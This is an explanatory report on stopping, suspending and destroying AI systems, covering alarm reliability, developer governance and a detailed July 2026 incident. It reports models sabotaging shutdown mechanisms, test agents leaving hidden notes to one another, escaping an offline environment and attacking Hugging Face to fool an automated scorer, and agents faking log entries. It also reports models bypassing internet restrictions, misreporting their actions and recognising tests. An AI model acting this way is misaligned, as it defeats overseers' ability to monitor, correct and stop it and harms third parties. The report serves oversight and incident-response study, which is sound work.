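# Kill switches and destructive measures against AI systems: who decides, under what powers, and what cannot be undone

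## What counts as a kill switch, a suspension and a destructive measure

In debates about artificial intelligence, a kill switch is the technical capability to stop an AI system. Governments and AI companies want one mainly for emergencies in which some evidence suggests that a system is acting outside its operators' control, and someone must decide what to do before anyone has established the facts. Until then, the system is a suspect AI system, which may be dangerous or may only be following a badly written instruction.

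A decision to intervene against an AI system might start when a monitoring program reports that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) has logged in to a server unrelated to its task. The engineer on duty cannot yet tell whether the agent is pursuing an aim nobody gave it, an outsider has hijacked it, or a colleague set its permissions too wide. The engineer could stop the model, the company that rents out the servers could cut them off, and the customer who put the agent to work could cancel its passwords. A minister might also have the power to order any of them to do more. These actions differ in how much they stop, how many bystanders they harm and, most importantly, whether anyone can reverse them.

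### How a large model runs, and where people can stop it

Training gives a developer a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, as the legal scholar Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Weights stored on a disk do nothing until someone runs them to produce an answer or an action, a process called inference that usually takes place on specialised chips.

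A developer with many customers loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres, and routes each request to whichever group has room. A single model therefore runs as many identical copies doing different jobs, and switching off one building may only send the work to another. Data centres also have backup systems that save running work during an outage (The Indian Express, 2026), and these may keep the service running through a poorly planned attempt to stop it.

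Most business customers never hold the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers through an API, so the developer can stop inference for one customer or for all of them. The developer has less control when the weights are held elsewhere. Some developers publish their weights for download, after which nobody can shut down every copy. When the software runs on a customer's own premises, a remote shutdown requires a way into the customer's machine that the customer has not disabled, according to a legal explainer on Mondaq, a site for law-firm articles. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates the shutdown of a system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. For a system that has escaped, it instead suggests ways to locate the system and slow its spread.

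Agents add another place to intervene. The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A separate, ordinary program reads that output and sends the email using credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account. The legal scholar Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that an operator can therefore halt an agent by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. The software company MuleSoft sells a product based on this principle. An operator can use it to block a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, according to the Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

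Cancelling one agent's credentials leaves the model running for everybody else, which is usually the reason to choose it. Stopping inference halts every agent that depends on the model, including those that were working properly. Neither step recalls outputs that have already been sent. As Perez notes, a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions to other systems, and someone has to find and close each of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about larger processes involving several systems and organisations, where switching off the original machine may help but not end the problem if people have already acted on the outputs.

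### Capability, authority and destruction

In public debate, people use "kill switch" to mean the capability to stop a system, the legal authority to order a stop, and sometimes the act of destroying the system. This causes much confusion, because any one of these can exist without the others.

The capability to stop an AI system is a matter of engineering. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) borrows its definition from industrial control, where an emergency-stop button or a nuclear reactor's shutdown rods are treated as part of the surroundings of the process, not the process itself. Perez cites experiments that support this separation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The results show that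 telling a model to stop is a poor substitute for being able to stop it, though the set-ups were contrived and provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Authority to stop an AI system comes from law and company rules, and a person can be able to stop a system without having that authority. Perez also recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown worked, but the stranger had no right to order it, and it destroyed records that the legitimate owner might have wanted.

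Conversely, a government may have clear authority over a company whose model runs partly abroad. The trade publication A-Team Insight notes that a domestic order may reach one part of the service while the backup environment, or the software that controls the whole service, is in another country. The ability to stop a system is often divided within a single country too. According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it.

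Perez tried to measure how often each ingredient is absent, which is hard to do, by having two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly had some practical means of intervening but nobody with clear authority to do so. Those involving vehicles, robots and agentic systems mostly lacked the means. Machine coding of public reports is imprecise, and few of these incidents resembled an emergency over a runaway system. Still, this evidence suggests that a legislature that supplies only authority, or an engineer who supplies only a switch, would fix about half of the problem, and that the two fixes would help with different kinds of system.

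Destruction needs separate treatment because being able to stop a system, or having the authority to order a stop, does not imply being able or allowed to destroy it. Developers often withdraw old models without erasing them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring one back.

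### What can be undone

Throttling, the mildest measure, gives a system fewer chips or lets it handle fewer requests. An operator reverses it by changing a setting. Suspension stops the system but keeps the weights and records, so the operator can restart it. A destructive measure deletes or physically destroys the system, or the infrastructure it depends on, and nobody can fully reverse it.

Destructive measures differ in what they permanently destroy, so a minister told that a measure is "irreversible" should ask exactly what could not be recovered. Deleting the weights ends the model only if no other copy exists. If a thief has a copy, or the system has copied itself to another machine, the developer's deletion ends the service to customers and destroys much of the evidence, but the threat remains. Wrecking a data centre takes out the chips, and everything else that ran on them, for a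 long time, but a backup of the weights in another building survives and will run on other hardware.

The best argument in the literature for going beyond suspension is that a stopped system may still be a threat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts the incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes its cause, and warns that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would bring back the original danger. A hostile system might, for example, have left dormant copies on scattered devices. The most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale is to shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. The paper notes that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment on which enormous numbers of people depend.

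Even a temporary suspension can cause harm that cannot be undone. Suppose a hospital relies on a model to flag urgent scans overnight, and the developer suspends it from midnight to six. The model comes back unchanged, but a patient whose bleed nobody spotted during those hours may never fully recover. The harm depends on who is using the service and how long they go without it. The Mondaq explainer gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to sign up new clients. The practice could cope without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

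Industrial regulators have known for decades that cutting the power to a chemical plant can release the pressure and heat that the running process was containing. Perez recounts that the law therefore requires trained operators to shut the plant down in a set order. An AI service that supports other services may also need a staged shutdown, in which dependent users move to a backup first. That takes time, which a dangerous system could exploit, and knowledge that operators may not have. A-Team Insight considers it more proportionate to shut down only the suspect workload, but that requires a map of which services depend on which. Without one, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running, which can also do irreversible harm, and disabling infrastructure that serves many people unconnected to that system.

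### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. This definition follows *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, which adds that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the system to do harm, and blocking that person's access may be enough to stop it. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does the wrong thing, but an operator who notices can stop it without the system interfering.

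Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of the cloud service AWS, causing an outage of more than thirteen hours. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places this close to loss of control, because a fault of that kind could prevent a government or a company board from meeting and making decisions. Under the narrower definition, it looks like an expensive malfunction. Loss of control can also overlap with misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous system. Such an event would begin as misuse, but blocking the culprit's account would no longer end it.

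A deeper disagreement concerns how bad things must get before the term applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That definition is sensible for marking off the worst cases but would be a poor trigger for an emergency order, since officials can hardly know in the first hour how costly regaining control will be. Under the AI Kill Switch Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered system would only have to pursue an unintended goal outside structured testing, so a great deal of everyday software trouble might qualify.

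Treating loss of control as a matter of degree is more useful for someone who has to act. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adopts a scale by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that runs from a deviation, which people can contain easily, through severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, to permanent loss of control. One advantage of the scale is that a case can move along it while officials are still arguing. The scale does not specify the point at which an emergency response should begin, and in 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for that anywhere.

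### False alarms and missed threats

A false alarm is a judgement that a safe system is dangerous, and a missed threat is a judgement that a dangerous system is safe or not yet worth acting on. Both errors occur with even the simplest stop mechanism, as Perez shows with the red button beside an escalator.

Making a stop button more conspicuous leads to more rescues but also more pranks. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once left its escalator stop buttons unadvertised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after someone was strangled by an escalator.

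The same trade-off appears wherever people act on uncertain evidence, because dangerous and harmless systems can look alike at first. In an invented example, a developer receives 1,000 alarms in a year, of which 10 are real. If it suspends the system at every alarm, it misses no real threats but interrupts its customers needlessly 990 times. If it waits for a second, independent sign of trouble, it might cut the needless interruptions to 50. But if 2 of the 10 real cases don't show that second sign in time, it will miss those two threats. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes time, and the developer must decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime.

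Somebody therefore has to choose what happens by default. OpenAI has chosen to risk pausing over a false alarm. According to Axios, its responders must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. That rule seems reasonable for a pause that an engineer can lift in the next half-hour, but not for deleting the weights.

Until 2026 most of this was theoretical. In June of that year, a U.S. export-control order aimed at foreign users took two Claude models offline for everyone, because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken out and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, whose own defences stopped them. Perez observes that neither stop relied on a law made for stopping AI.

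## Establishing whether an AI system is out of control

Before anyone stops a suspect AI system, investigators need to learn whether the reported behaviour happened, whether a person directed it, where copies of the system are running, and whether the problem is growing. They will rarely have time to answer all of these questions. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, but leaves it outside the scope of a framework for managing incidents. He argues that responders should be able to act even when verification works badly, because some incidents could move faster than people can decide. That is a good reason to build stop mechanisms that work quickly, but it is less help to an official who has just received an alarm and must decide whether to use one.

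Some alarms report events that never happened, because a sensor is broken or data from a safety drill has entered the live monitoring system. Others are triggered by real behaviour that somebody authorised. Developers regularly have models attack computer systems to measure how well they do it, so a log full of break-in attempts may come from a test that is going as planned.

If a person is directing the system, it is a case of misuse, and the police can look for that person. If a foreign government is behind it, the response becomes a matter of defence and diplomacy. Attribution can be difficult, as it was for players in a RAND crisis exercise. If nobody is directing the system, there is no one to call it off, and responders have to find every machine it runs on. They can estimate how long they have from how fast it is spreading. They can spend a day watching an agent confined to one server,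 but not one that reaches a new server every ten minutes.

It also matters whether the system reacts to its investigators. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In the accidental kind, automated systems might drive each other into a spiral that ends once someone disconnects them. In the adversarial kind, a system adapts to each step responders take. An adversarial system might also tamper with the evidence, which would throw doubt on everything else the investigators had found.

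### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to leave notes for one another in a software service they shared, and by 8 July they had used that service to reach the internet.

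Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the intrusion was carried out by an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Agents running on the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The three work for or with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

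OpenAI had received several warnings by then. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the shared service offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem had not understood that the agents were communicating, or what that meant.

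In June and early July, the responders correctly identified where the activity came from, which may have reassured them because a hacking test is supposed to produce break-in attempts. But they needed to establish whether the agents had gone beyond the test, and no alert was set up to detect that.

Hugging Face noticed the attack separately, when its own AI-based monitoring connected several suspicious signals. Its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know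 which model powered it. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI laboratory (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*).

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the breach until about a week after the event. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of internal credentials led OpenAI's staff to the agents, but they still saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own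 clean-up, and its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, the two companies' records established the link within a day, which neither company had been able to do alone.

The consequences might have been greater if the same evidence had pointed abroad, even with no more damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model was responsible, and concludes that this would have been an international crisis. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public evidence did not rule out a Chinese company's model.

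Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents had stopped running around the start of 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Other agents attacked OpenAI's network and had gained administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, blocked ExploitGym from running, and reduced the research environment's internet connections.

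Finding all the copies took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI was searching its own research systems for a model it had built, so investigators looking for stolen weights on other people's computers should expect to do worse.

The agents' aim also remained uncertain for weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside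 their task. Responders who mistake an intruder's aim may fail to predict what it does next. If they think it wants one file, they may expect it to stop once it has the file, even though an intruder trying to defeat the checks on its work has a reason to continue.

*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that OpenAI also changed its view of the incident, which it first understood mainly as a security issue and only later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI's security team repaired the hole on 5 July, a reasonable response to a break-in, but the agents that had made it were still free to look for another, and they found one within days.

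### What an alarm is worth

If real cases are rare, even a very good alarm will usually be wrong when it fires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer reviews 100,000 episodes of unusual behaviour and that one in 1,000 is a real loss of control. The alarm fires in 95% of the real cases and 2% of the harmless ones. Most of the alarms come from harmless episodes because there are so many more of them. The developer then adds an independent cross-check, which fires in 90% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones.

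| Episodes | Real | Harmless | Chance that one is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those reviewed | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Those where the alarm fires | 95 | 1,998 | about 4.5% |
| Those where the cross-check fires as well | 85.5 | 99.9 | about 46% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds before any evidence are 1 to 999. The alarm is 47.5 times as likely to fire in a real case as in a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.02), so the odds rise to about 1 to 21. The cross-check is 18 times as likely to fire in a real case (0.90 divided by 0.05), so the odds rise again to about 0.86 to 1, a probability of about 46%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the measure and what it would destroy, as discussed in "Weighing a measure that cannot be undone".

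The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If one episode in 50 is real, the probability that this one is real is about 49% given the alarm alone and about 95% given the two together. ExploitGym, with capable agents, reduced safeguards and tasks that may have been impossible, surely belonged to a riskier class than a customer's agent booking flights, but nobody has enough recorded cases to estimate the starting figure reliably for either. An adviser who gives a minister one probability should therefore also state the starting figure it assumes and how the probability would change if that figure were ten times higher or lower.

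### When both checks read the same log

Multiplying by 18 is valid only if the cross-check's errors are independent of the alarm's. Suppose both read the system's activity log, and a fault in the log can set off both. If the cross-check now fires in half of the harmless episodes that have already triggered the alarm, instead of 5% of them, the probability after both have fired is about 8%. If it always fires when the alarm does, the probability stays at 4.5%, and the second warning gives officials no additional evidence.

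Deliberate falsification makes a clean result misleading as well. If the log is honest, a cross-check that finds nothing after an alarm reduces the probability that the system is out of control from 4.5% to about 0.5%. But if an out-of-control system can clean up the log between the alarm and the cross-check, the cross-check will find nothing in every real case and in most harmless ones. The true probability after a clean result is then about 4.8%, nearly ten times what the investigators believe. If the system can alter the log before the alarm is triggered, there will be no alarm.

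Agents in the July incident worked on falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The entries they noticed were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors use. But the transcripts it gave to outside investigators contained outputs the agents had faked, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful falsification.

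Their own method had a weakness of the same kind. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident, to search for falsified entries. It missed some cases, which they attributed mostly to how complicated the falsification was. Repeating the search with another developer's model would be an easy way to test that explanation.

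Records that the suspect system cannot reach are much better evidence than records it can. They might include the victim's logs, network traffic recorded by a separate company, or a cloud provider's count of the chips in use. Investigators have to check that the system cannot reach these records, since it may have access even to those kept by a different team or shown on a different screen. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI and access to cloud credentials, so a second log kept inside that cluster would have been little better than the first.

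### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Military officers have faced this problem with far less time. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a massive Soviet launch. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. All the screens drew on the same computer system, which contained data from a training exercise, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. Officers discovered the mistake within minutes by checking directly with the radars and satellites, which had detected no missiles.

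On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not wait for independent evidence, because ground radars could not detect incoming missiles until they rose above the horizon several minutes later. He reported a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The radars detected nothing, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhausts.

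In 1979 a direct check of the sensors showed that the alarm was false. In 1983 Petrov judged the alarm false because it did not fit his idea of a real attack, and the radars only confirmed this afterwards. An official facing a suspect AI system has much less to base a judgement on. A real loss of control might well begin with an agent scanning a network, so the small scale of an alarm is not evidence that it is false. An AI system might also be able to alter the data used to monitor it, whereas an incoming missile could not alter radar data.

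### Testing the suspect

One way to get more evidence is to run a copy of the system in a sealed environment and see whether it misbehaves again. However, recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank study that applies the warning methods of intelligence agencies to AI, cites evidence that systems can adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Misbehaviour in such a test is still informative, but if the copy behaves well, it may only have recognised the test.

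In the same invented example, suppose a harmless system passes the test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. A pass then lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 46% to about 44%, which should not change anybody's mind. If a dangerous system recognised the test less often and passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the probability to about 15%.

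A re-run can mislead investigators even if the model does not suspect it is being tested. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. An investigator who re-ran a suspect model in that setup might therefore clear the model that caused the incident. The re-run has to copy the original conditions, including the impossible tasks and the other agents, which makes it slower to set up and more dangerous to run.

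### What RAND recommends for detection and escalation

Somani and colleagues had identified several of these weaknesses a year before the incident. They found that detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks, and that people could run or modify downloadable models with little oversight. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers and researchers make their benchmarks more reliable, and that governments improve information sharing and track computing resources. Tracking those resources would help most with finding copies, since a large model needs many chips and somebody usually bills for them. Better benchmarks would help less as long as models can recognise them.

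The July incident points to a simpler gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

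Somani and colleagues want developers to set written rules for when a concern must be passed on, and to rehearse following them. They also ask governments to consider compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, to protect employees who raise concerns, and to coordinate more closely with developers and with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. With such written rules, the late-May observation might have reached the people who had to decide in July whether to restart the tests. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

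Such rules need thresholds, which are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes six levels, from 0, where nobody has observed warning signs, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The July incident is hard to place on this scale because it began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but involved concealment and real harm to another company, both of which appear in the description of level 4. The levels suit a government following the risk over months better than an engineer who has to decide about one system within hours. The engineer would find a list of specific events more useful, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment that is supposed to be offline.

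Compulsory reporting might have made the greatest difference to attribution. OpenAI told the maker of the shared software about one of the software's flaws on 6 July, and Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by 16 July, but no public authority is known to have had information from both companies. An official who knew that OpenAI had found its agents in control of an internal service one weekend, and that an unidentified swarm of agents had broken into Hugging Face the next, would at least have known to contact OpenAI first.

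## What the developer decides before a government steps in

A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's network on 27 June 2026. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a position to stop them but let the test continue. Most emergencies over a suspect AI system will probably start this way. The developer sees the first evidence and can act on it fastest, while officials may hear nothing for days. A lot therefore depends on who inside the company may order a stop, and on what they stand to lose by doing so.

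### Who may stop a model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI made that committee independent, it also gave it the power to postpone a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

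These rules suit a planned release better than a sudden emergency. If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask for a fast track, and the advisory group's chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the chief executive, but the framework sets no deadline for either step. The 2025 revision also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous testing of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a separate incident response plan for emergencies. Response teams investigate and contain the incident, and the company works out whether the law requires a report. The outline does not identify who on those teams may order a stop.

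Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 version gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. It also committed Anthropic to withdraw a model it could not adequately protect, or in the extreme case to delete the model's weights. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the response to a dangerous capability to committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

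Outside evaluators have much less power, though they can stop their own tests. OpenAI promises independent testing only where available and feasible, and its advisory group can choose whether to ask outside experts for an opinion. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from a test of an OpenAI model, which had been using real accounts and services outside the test's boundary. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The institute could do this because it ran the tests on machines it controlled.

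### How the decisions went in 2026

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, "Critical" means roughly that the model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had.

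OpenAI continued some work on Astra in the meantime. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that some Astra training and evaluations already met the company's new security requirements, while many other jobs remained paused. That is a defensible reading of the rule because the company was writing the missing safeguards at the time. But this kind of trigger leaves the developer to judge when the halt begins and when it ends.

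OpenAI announced at least four stops between July and September, and each left some of its work running.

| Occasion | What OpenAI stopped | Duration | What the stop left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, others were still paused in mid-August | Runs without those abilities |
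| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| After an agent reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still in force in mid-November | Anything short of release |

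The September incident is the most instructive for emergencies because the alarm worked but the stop still came late. A research model in training was supposed to be offline. It found that the service its environment used to look up web addresses could reach the internet, and used that service to question a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff became unsure whether it should stop at all. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

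By then OpenAI already had its rule of pausing anything that responders could not clear within 30 minutes. This alarm was real, so they could not have cleared it, and following the rule would have ended the run about two hours sooner. The staff may have taken the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that no stop was needed.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job still has permission to run before the model produces any output. A monitoring system can withdraw that permission itself, and the job then stops within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. In September the hours were spent deciding, so letting the monitor give the order would have helped much more than a 35-second stop. Giving the monitor this authority will also produce more false alarms, but in research these mostly waste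 computing time and an afternoon of a researcher's work.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was more orderly. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult work, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to work around restrictions that were put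 there deliberately.

OpenAI announced this the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been useful. The decision is evidence that a developer can act against its commercial interest without being ordered to. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI already had test results and no customers yet depended on the model. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already use would be harder.

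In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders in calling for slower development. These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks a pause works only when rivals pause too. But they leave a government with less to rely on, because Anthropic no longer has a unilateral commitment to pause that anyone could hold it to.

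On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean a small part of the workforce, and the employees who talk to reporters may be the most worried. Still, they have seen models that outside officials have probably not used.

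### Keeping a model internal leaves it running

Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some dangers, notably criminals using the model, but it would not stop the model from running. OpenAI separates research, in which it trains and tests models in sealed environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. Employees can connect an internally deployed model to the internet and to the company's message channels, code and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on a model's good behaviour as the model gains access.

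OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July incident, so a decision to withhold it from the public would have changed nothing. In another case, OpenAI gave some employees limited, monitored access to a model built to work on long tasks. When the model met restrictions, it often kept looking for ways around them, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI describes an internal test in which this persistence became a security problem. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company withdrew access, added new tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring the model on a restricted basis. Withdrawing access stopped those employees from using the model, which withholding a public release would not have done.

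An internal model is safer in some ways because it has fewer users, most of them work near someone who can switch it off, and no outside service, such as a hospital, depends on it. But fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong, and the model may have better access to the developer's own systems than any customer would. An official who hears that a company has "held back" a model should ask whether it is still running and what systems it can reach.

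### Why the developer should decide first, and why it might decide badly

One argument for leaving the first decision with the developer is that it may have information no one else has. In July, only OpenAI could match the intruding agents to a particular test, though it took too long to do so. Developers can also act faster and more precisely than a government. Control Room can stop one research job by its number and leave the rest running, whereas a minister would have to find the right company, explain the concern and wait for someone there to carry out the order.

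The case against leaving this decision to the developer is mostly about incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop would cost the developer $20 million, and that leaving a dangerous system running would cause $1 billion of harm, of which the developer expects to pay a tenth. Considering only its own losses, the developer should stop once the chance of danger exceeds 20%, because 20% of $100 million is $20 million. Counting everyone's losses, it should stop above 2% if the stop costs nobody else anything, or above 10% if it also costs customers $80 million. So a developer that ignores other people's losses can wait too long, but it can also stop too readily when its customers bear most of the cost.

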